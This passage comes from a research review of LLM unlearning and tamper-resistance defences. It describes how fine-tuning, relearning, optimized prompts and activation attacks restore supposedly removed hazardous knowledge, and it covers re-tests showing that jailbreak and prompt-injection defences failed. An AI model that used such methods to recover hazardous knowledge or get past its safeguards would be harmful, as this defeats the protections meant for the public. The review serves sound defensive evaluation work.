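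They first varied the random seed. The RepNoise code had kept the attack's training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. With shuffling turned on, the most successful of five runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates. For TAR, they repeated three of the published attacks five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks left the model's accuracy at chance and the third raised it to about 45%. The best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but came from runs that happened to go well for the defence. The revised TAR paper averages each attack over three seeds, but a real attacker would keep the best run.

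Next, they replaced the original fine-tuning code with a widely used public library and kept the same settings. The attacks became more consistent and generally stronger. The RepNoise code had errors, such as counting the padding added to short texts as material to be learned. About three quarters of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack.

A slight change to the learning rate schedule made a previously unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that in two of the original attacks, extremely large gradients made the loss spike in the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. With the changed schedule, most of that spike disappeared and the model recovered the knowledge. TAR may therefore have owed much of its resistance to instability at the start of the attacks, which is similar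 to the problem Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when they chose their loss.

Some of the knowledge was available without any attack. An early release of the TAR model scored near 25% on the standard version of the biology questions. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies, accuracy was above 45%. The second release fixed this weakness but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse on a wider range of tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused. Che and colleagues found a similar loss of ability in their TAR model, which could barely write.

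Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model for 1,000 steps on its retain set, and most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions returned. The run used far more biology text than the ten passages that undid RMU, so new learning could explain part of the recovery, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. RepNoise lost most of its effect after training on just 100 harmless examples.

The TAR paper also presented its results in a way that made the defence look stronger. Its main table averaged results over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and LoRA largely defeated TAR in the paper's own results. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be under 31%, but someone deciding whether to release the weights would need to know about the 65%.

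These results refute the claim that the released TAR model could withstand fine-tuning within the limits its authors had set. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and suggest stating the limits as precisely as safe makers do. For example, a safe rated "TL-15" has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Someone with the weights can also attack a model without fine-tuning it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested defences of this kind with simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate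 prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Flattening the loss around the unlearned model

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, start from the observation that NPO leaves a model at a steep spot, where a small movement of the weights undoes the forgetting. They apply sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, an existing technique for finding flatter spots:

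$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \; \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the worst movement of the weights within a distance $\rho$, and $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain losses. Each training step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest. It then calculates the gradient of the forget loss at that point and applies it to the weights from before the move. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimising

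$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

which penalises steepness directly. The simulated attacker takes a single step, against 64 in TAR, so training is much cheaper.

The attacks on Zephyr-7B used 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, with results averaged over five random draws. The table shows the scores converted to accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model gets about 64%.

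| Method | No attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |

SAM slows the recovery but lowers the MMLU score by two points. Even with SAM, 60 examples restored about three quarters of what unlearning had removed, and an attacker who has 60 suitable documents could probably find more. The evidence is better for the query-only claim, since an optimized prompt that substantially weakened plain NPO had no effect on the SAM version.

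SAM is also designed to protect against only very small changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues limit the size of these changes, $\rho$, to 0.01, measured over all the parameters together. With Adam, the usual optimizer, one fine-tuning step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move a model with 7 billion parameters about 80 times that far. Any resistance to longer attacks must come from smoothing the loss over a wider region, which the method encourages but doesn't ensure.

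Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM's benefits varied across settings and often came with a loss of general ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, mentions a report that SAM matches TAR's robustness with a small fraction of the computation, though Qi and colleagues' results suggest that TAR's robustness is itself limited.

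Researchers continued this work in 2026. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adapts SAM to models that take images as well as text. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a method called BECON to NPO and tests it on Zephyr-7B, also with up to 60 examples. After the largest attack, accuracy was 36% with BECON and 63% with NPO alone; Fan and colleagues had reported 55% for SAM. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes MCU, which works on minor components of a model's internal representations. Adding MCU to RMU and to one other method lowered accuracy after relearning on all three datasets tested.

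These are real improvements on the same small tests, but even attacks lasting hundreds of steps made TAR look more robust than it was. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method, K-FADE, and several earlier ones with 200 steps of fine-tuning, and none withstood it. K-FADE can still help companies that keep their weights private, because they can save the change it makes to the weights and reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model. Reapplying it lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions even for models trained directly on the forget set.

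### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. In their main experiment, the forget set was 500 untypical pictures of aeroplanes. The retrained model classified about half of them correctly, and further training on the retain set didn't change that. Models from several unlearning methods also started near 50%, but the same training, which included none of the forgotten pictures, brought them to nearly 100%. Since this training didn't improve the retrained model, information injection can be ruled out as the cause.

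The methods that failed in this way had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the unlearned weights predicted resistance quite well, so they designed methods to increase it. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original:

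$$\min_\theta \; \ell_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. They attacked the results with ten passes through the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. Both methods resisted much better than earlier ones, but they were also among the worst at classifying new pictures. TAR, applied as a second stage to three different unlearning methods, added no resistance at all. It was designed for language models, so that failure says little about how it performs there.

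It is equally uncertain whether the distance methods would work on language models. Siddiqui and colleagues could repair their noisy classifiers with nearly all of the original training data, whereas a language model's retain set is a tiny sample of its training data. Compressing the classifiers also recovered none of the forgotten material, while compressing many unlearned language models does recover some, so the two kinds of model evidently differ in how they retain it.

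### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by using distillation to test whether a model that behaves exactly like a retrained one has forgotten anything.

In "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning", researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When both were trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the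 English-only model. Tests with arithmetic gave the same pattern. These results weaken any score, such as TOFU's forget quality, that treats resemblance to a retrained model's outputs as proof of removal, because a model can match those outputs and still hold the knowledge.

The experiment also suggests a method. A developer first unlearns the model in the ordinary way, then distils it into a student with random weights. The student copies what the teacher does and never receives the weights that hold the suppressed knowledge. Because this costs nearly as much as training from scratch, Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly damages the unlearned model before repairing it by distillation:

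$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ made the student more resistant, but repairing it took more compute. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect in the same 500-step tests. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the most successful one at each point, which is the right way to report an attack.

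However, Korean and English are much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO ($\alpha = 0.25$) to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. In seven kinds of relearning test, the treated model relearned more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. But its MMLU score fell by almost five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That explanation is plausible, but the strong result has still been shown only on toy tasks.

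### Keeping the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the material out of the training data so that it would not have to be removed from the model later. They had a language model list technical terms from WMDP's biology forget set, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The stricter of their two filters deleted every such document, about 8% of the total. The other used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering with both the term list and the classifier added less than 1% to the computation required. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and saw no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

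The attack was far larger than those in the unlearning papers, with 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the papers that the WMDP questions draw on. It included two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

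This is better evidence than any of the removal methods can offer, only partly because of the size of the attack. An unlearned model that answers correctly after relearning may have had the knowledge all along, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the attacker's data. The difficulty of attacking a filtered model therefore depends on how hard that data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and their attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, though nobody has measured how hard that would be.

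WMDP experiments have always lacked a model that never learned the hazardous material, and the filtered models could also serve that purpose. Researchers could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then compare how fast it and its filtered counterpart learn the same texts.

One limit of this evidence is that it comes from the team that built the filter, as the first results for TAR came from its designers. Another is that the models were weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second version that scores each answer without showing the alternatives. In relearning tests too, a rise from 25% to 45% could mean that a model has learned a trick for taking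 the test.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, where other groups have had poor results.

A filtered model can also use hazardous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. Anyone who can find the right paper, or connect the model to a search tool, can get around the filter, although someone who can find the paper may not need much help from the model. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting, stopped models from using the supplied text and worked well with filtering. But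 every defence, including the combined ones, failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract.

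## How often papers test recovery and how often methods fail

No published survey seems to count how many unlearning papers tune their baselines, repeat their runs or try to recover what they removed. The nearest figures cover other practices. *MUBox* (2025) found that 28 of 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers had released their code and 15 had not. It classes the other six as purely theoretical, although its selection rules required an experiment. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a systematic review, found 972 papers by keyword in July 2024 and reviewed 103 from leading venues. Its plan was to record each paper's techniques, metrics and datasets, but not its tuning, seeds or recovery tests.

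The closest thing to a count of tuning practices is Chew and colleagues' check of eight multimodal benchmarks, five of which used the same settings for every method. Lanyon and colleagues call evaluation with a single training seed "a common practice in the literature", but this is an informed impression, not a count. A proper count would take a few weeks of reading. A random sample of fifty papers would estimate the share that follow each practice to within about 14 percentage points.

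### What four recent papers report

Four method papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much practice varies. They are not a random sample, so the table below can't be used to estimate percentages for the field.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) proposes CLReg, an extra loss term that pushes a model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DareU, which trains a classifier to guess whose data an answer came from, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the model away from answers attributed to the forgotten source.

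Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that making one answer less likely makes its paraphrases more likely. After NPO, for example, a model no longer repeated the sentence it had learned about an invented author's language, but it answered that she mainly writes in English, the fact it was meant to forget. Their two methods, BS-T and BS-S, also lower the probability of the model's own most likely alternatives. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) aim to let a company show that it has honoured a deletion request. GapWiden trains a measurable difference into the unlearned model, and GapVeil hides that difference from users.

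| Paper | Tuning | Seeds | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Khanna | About one setting tuned per baseline, then 20 combinations for CLReg | Three, for one comparison | 64 training steps on 40 forget-set examples |
| Lu and colleagues | Four learning rates for the baselines | Three | Reworded questions; further training on the forget set |
| Li and colleagues | Search ranges listed for all methods | Main results are single figures | None in the main text |
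| Tiwary and colleagues | One setting listed per method | Main results are single figures | Membership test on written answers |

CLReg improved the overall score of all five base methods on all five test settings, but each base method was tuned first and the CLReg version then got up to 20 more tuning tries. Picking the best of these tries probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because 14 of 16 configurations in a separate check beat the method without CLReg. For a method called UNDIAL, Tang and Khanna also gave the CLReg version a small retain term that the plain version lacked. On TOFU, the CLReg version's forgetting score was slightly lower and its usefulness was higher, which is the effect a retain term would have by itself.

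Tang and Khanna also did not tune how long the baselines trained. With Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, adding CLReg to SimNPO raised the overall score by 0.073. They later ran a control, starting from a different copy of the trained model, in which training plain SimNPO for 15 passes instead of 10 raised its score by 0.046.

Lu and colleagues tried four learning rates for their baselines, but none seems to have suited gradient ascent. The version they selected for TOFU answered every forget question with gibberish. If even the lowest learning rate tried is too high, a baseline can look as bad as if it had not been tuned.

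Across their three seeds on Qwen3-8B, a baseline called SCRN had an average word overlap of 0.57 with the forgotten answers, plus or minus 0.38, so a single run could have shown almost complete forgetting or almost none. Li, Wang and colleagues report that BS-S beats NPO by 0.01 on TOFU's largest task with both of the larger models they tested, but they give only a single figure for each result, so readers can't tell whether a gap that small would appear again in another run.

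### How strong the recovery tests were

Only two of the four papers report training the unlearned model again. Tang and Khanna found that within 32 steps of retraining, a model unlearned with plain SimNPO regained 53% of what it had lost. Adding CLReg reduced the recovery for SimNPO in all three seeds and for GradDiff by about two thirds. It made no useful difference for NPO, where the model had relearned almost nothing even without CLReg. They conclude that CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it, which is a fair reading of results from one attack at one learning rate.

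Lu and colleagues report that DareU resists relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers. They measure resistance by how much word overlap rises from each model's starting point. The model scored 0.91 before unlearning. DareU started at 0.41, so it had much less room to rise than gradient ascent, which started at 0.00, or the "I don't know" model, which started at 0.03. The retrained model is a fairer comparison because it started at 0.38, and it relearned more slowly than DareU. By the paper's own test, DareU probably left some of the knowledge in place.

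GapVeil drafts each answer with the original model, which still has all the knowledge, and uses the unlearned model only to decide which drafts to reject. Tiwary and colleagues write that GapWiden resists "superficial recovery", but the membership test they report measures whether an outsider can tell that a record has been deleted, not whether anyone can recover it. They state clearly that the weights must stay secret, and they warn that using the method on an open-weight model would carry severe privacy risks.

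Li, Wang and colleagues describe unlearning as less vulnerable than content filters to jailbreaks and retraining attacks, citing earlier work. The recovery tests of the past two years make that a poor starting assumption. Both relearning tests described here used TOFU, whose facts are recent and isolated, even though both papers (Tang and Khanna; Li, Wang and colleagues) also report results on WMDP.

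### Claims and outcomes

For methods that outsiders have attacked, a common yardstick is the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovered:

$$S = \frac{a_{\text{attacked}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on the forget questions. $S$ is 0 if the attack recovered nothing and 1 if the model did as well as before unlearning. This puts methods that lowered accuracy by different amounts on one scale, but $S$ becomes unstable when the drop was very small. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, DPO lowered accuracy by 5.3 points and the attack restored 5.9, so $S$ is 1.11.

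The table applies this measure to published scores. The NPO and RMU rows use WMDP biology questions and Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Designers' claim | Independent test | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter method | Effectively erases recall of the books | Questions in Russian | Facts came back; no accuracy figure |
| RMU | Even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge | Łucki and colleagues, optimized prompt | 70% |
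| RMU | As above | Łucki and colleagues, ten retain-set passages | 92% |
| NPO | Forgets with far less damage to the model | Łucki and colleagues, optimized prompt | 47% |
| NPO | As above | Łucki and colleagues, ten retain-set examples | 66% |
| SimNPO | Better trade-off, and robust to relearning | Ataee and Triantafillou, 50 forget-set documents | 95% |
| RepNoise | Refusals survive fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues, five shuffled runs | Almost as harmful as an undefended model at two of three learning rates |
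| TAR | Withstands hundreds of fine-tuning steps | Qi and colleagues, best of five runs | At least 75% |

Not all of these outcomes contradict the designers' claims. NPO's paper was about avoiding collapse and made no claim about resisting attackers. RMU's designers had already reported that further training brought the knowledge back, so recovery with ten passages confirms that weakness, though with far less data than they had used. The optimized prompt bears more directly on their claim about jailbreaks. The results for SimNPO, RepNoise and TAR are the most damaging, because the designers of each had claimed resistance to further training, and further training undid the method's effect.

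### Concept erasure in image generators

Unlearning methods for image generators have a similar record. Concept erasure tries to stop a text-to-image model from producing something specific, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a celebrity's face. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested seven such methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. An image generator first turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Without changing the model's weights, Pham and colleagues searched for new embeddings, corresponding to no real word, that would make the model draw the erased concept, and they found such embeddings for all seven methods.

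The seven-out-of-seven result has two limits. First, the search needs example pictures of the concept, and researchers originally developed this kind of search to teach image generators new objects from a handful of photographs. Some of the recovered content could therefore be information injected by the search. The best control would be to run the same search on a generator that had never seen the concept. Second, the test assumes someone who can compute gradients through the model and feed in an arbitrary embedding. A person who has downloaded the model can do this, but a customer typing into a text box can't. The result is therefore strong evidence against the weights claim and weaker evidence against the query-only claim.

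### Why there is no single failure rate

The share of methods that fail depends on what counts as an attack and what counts as failure, even within one study, so these results can't be added up into a single figure such as nine in ten. Che and colleagues attacked eight methods on the same model. The table shows what share of the lost accuracy the attacks recovered, calculated from the study's scores.

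| Method | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 4% | 93% |
| RMU | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 18% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 2% | 88% |
| ELM | 30% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 5% | 91% |
| TAR | 2% | 19% |
| PB&J | 3% | 85% |

If failure means that an attacker recovers at least half of the lost accuracy, none of the eight methods failed against prompts, and seven failed against changes to activations or weights. If the threshold is 90%, only three failed against these stronger attacks. The failure rate in this one study is therefore 0%, 38% or 88%, depending on the type of attack and the threshold, which testers choose differently.

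Access matters most when testers assume more of it than a method's designers did. RMU was designed for companies that keep their weights private. Relearning tests on it are still useful because other people do release unlearned models, but it is unfair to count a failed test as a failure of RMU to do what it was designed for.

Testers also choose which methods to attack, and they pick well-known ones with downloadable models. A method that many groups attack is more likely to fail at least once. If each attack independently has a 30% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six will succeed. An obscure method may have no reported failures only because nobody has attacked it.

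Publication adds another distortion. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $p_F$ the chance that a tester publishes after a successful attack, and $p_S$ the chance after an unsuccessful one. The failure rate among published tests is then

$$\frac{r\,p_F}{r\,p_F + (1-r)\,p_S}$$

If half of all methods fail, and testers publish 90% of the attacks that succeed but only 30% of those that don't, the published failure rate will be 75%. Nobody knows the real values. Publication bias can also lower the rate, because designers willingly publish attacks that failed against their own method, as in the first papers on TAR and RepNoise.

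A random sample would avoid the problem of chosen targets. Suppose someone drew eight methods at random, ran the same attack on each, and all eight failed. If the true failure rate were $r$, this would happen with probability $r^8$. The lowest rate that isn't ruled out at the 95% level solves

$$r^8 = 0.05, \qquad r = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

If all eight methods failed, the true failure rate would be at least 69%, with 95% confidence, so about three methods in ten could still hold up. The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent, but NPO grew out of gradient ascent, SimNPO grew out of NPO, and several others disturb activations much as RMU does. If the eight amounted to only four distinct designs, the bound would drop to 47%. Neither figure applies to the published record, because its methods weren't drawn at random.

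Given the record, when a paper proposes another heuristic method without a recovery test, readers can reasonably presume that most of the knowledge is still in the model, particularly if the model learned it in pretraining.

### One model, two testers

Results can differ widely even when the method, model and attack are nominally the same. In the clearest case, two groups attacked Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU. Łucki and colleagues raised its accuracy to 53.9%, and Diamant and colleagues to 36.4%. Measured from Łucki and colleagues' starting scores, the attacks recovered 70% and about 19% of the lost accuracy, respectively. If recovering half counts as failure, RMU failed only in Łucki and colleagues' experiment.

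The search for a prompt involves random choices, so luck may explain part of the gap. Effort and skill may explain more, since Łucki and colleagues had designed the adaptation and knew how to get the best results from it. Neither explanation makes the higher figure wrong, and that figure is the one to use when judging whether the knowledge survived, because a less successful second attempt doesn't undo it. The lower figure also matters when judging how easily an attacker could extract the knowledge, since a competent group with working code recovered much less.

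NPO's results show a similar spread. A model unlearned with NPO barely relearned in Tang and Khanna's test, which used 40 examples from TOFU. One regained 95% of what it had lost in Ataee and Triantafillou's test, which used 50 documents of hazardous text and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests differ in the kind of knowledge, model, amount of training and score used, so neither result is a mistake. But someone who read only the first would have concluded that NPO resists relearning.

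## The record in other crowded areas of AI safety

Research on adversarial examples has the longest comparable record. These are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers have been proposing defences for more than a decade, and others have repeatedly retested them.

This problem has an exact definition. The robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ on $n$ pictures is

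$$A_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. In one common setting, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that survive it. A weak attack therefore gives too high a figure, and a better one can only lower it.

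### Re-tests of image defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from that year's ICLR papers, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the model's weights. They excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without the weights. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Because they tested every eligible paper from the conference, the result can't be explained by a choice of easy targets. Nobody seems to have run a similar test of all the eligible unlearning papers from one conference.

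The two defences that held up were forms of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures. Their designers had already tested them against strong attacks and made modest claims. One defence classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, and the other about 15% under a tighter limit on changes to the pictures. The other seven defences had disrupted the signal that standard attacks follow, which made the attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Qi and colleagues later suspected that something similar was true of TAR, the unlearning method that trains against simulated attackers.

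More defence papers then began testing with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Every defence did much worse than its paper had claimed. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

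The table compares some of the original results with the later ones.

| Defence | Re-tested in | Measure | Original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 2018 | Accuracy under attack | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | Accuracy under attack | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | Accuracy under attack | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
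| The Odds are Odd | 2020 | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both did worse than adversarial training alone, so adding them to it had made the classifier easier to attack.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose their thirteen defences at random, so the thirteen failures give only a rough guide to the true failure rate. In a random sample, thirteen failures would put that rate at 79% or more, with 95% confidence. But they avoided near-duplicates, which makes their sample more informative than thirteen variations on one method.

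Nearly all of these papers had included an adaptive attack, so including one is weak evidence that a defence works. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues built stronger attacks using existing techniques. Unlearning researchers who add a standard relearning test could make the same mistake as those designers.

### Re-tests of language-model defences

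*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email. The researchers chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques, from added instructions to separate filters. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but in the re-tests they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against each of the four filters.

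Attacks on a defence called MELON give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given full details succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the attacks' success in this case therefore came from persistent search, not knowledge of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together broke the defence in every case, while the automated search did so in 69%. This shows that a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe, although the effort was unequal, with hundreds of people competing against one program.

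One of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers, is the representation rerouting method that prompt attacks barely affected in Che and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues report a 100% success rate against it on a benchmark of harmful requests. Both results could be right, since getting a model to comply with a request is different from getting it to answer a technical question correctly. But Nasr and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that Che and colleagues' prompt attacks recovered as much as prompts could.

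The re-tests provide little information about how much time and computing power an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. That is reasonable for small differences, but a company deciding whether to use a defence may also want to know whether it stops people who would give up after an hour. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers.

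### Preventing harmful answers

Two of the researchers behind these re-tests, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It compares the old goal of correct classification with the newer goal of a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the change to the image must be within a set limit and the label must be wrong. Harmful answers have no such definition, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. The attacker's options are also unlimited, since any text might bring out a harmful answer and some attackers can retrain the model. Retraining an image classifier would be pointless as an attack, because anyone can make a classifier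 worse. But an attacker who wants hazardous knowledge from a language model doesn't mind damaging the model as long as it still provides that knowledge.

Researchers also have to decide which attacks count. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text that is already in the prompt. The model produces harmful text, but the attack reveals nothing. Recovery tests for unlearning have the same fault when they supply the information the model was supposed to have unlearned. This problem has no real counterpart in image classification, where the attacker supplies a picture and succeeds if the classifier mislabels it.

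Because people can't read every answer, researchers often have another language model judge them. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. First, judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. Second, an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the judge rates harmless answers as harmful or harmful ones as harmless. Third, a defence may contain a filter much like the judge. A defence could even use the judge itself to block answers, and would get a perfect score even if it let harmful answers through.

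Unlearning is one of their case studies because researchers moved from deleting particular records to removing knowledge of whole subjects, and began to consider attackers who can retrain the model or edit its internals.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that researchers are finally working on real security problems instead of artificial ones. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying pictures, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to judge when each label applies. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. This reply is convincing for knowledge that a model could piece together from ordinary science, but less so for an isolated fact, such as a person's address.

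### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has had a different problem. Much of it has used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a model's activations $x$ and describes them with a long list of features $z$, most of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

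Here $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$, where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active features, so the network has to rebuild the activations from only a few features. Researchers hope each feature stands for a recognisable concept. They could then detect a concept by checking its feature, or steer the model by turning the feature up.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared this approach with simpler ones on 500 concepts and two Gemma models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For detection, the score is the AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5.

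| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting here means telling the model to include the concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1, so they had a stake in how it performed, though prompting beat it at steering by a wide margin.

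The sparse autoencoders' features came with labels written by another language model, and Wu and colleagues warn that poor labels explain at least part of the bad result. Their figures support this for detection, where choosing features using labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, and the better-chosen features did not improve steering.

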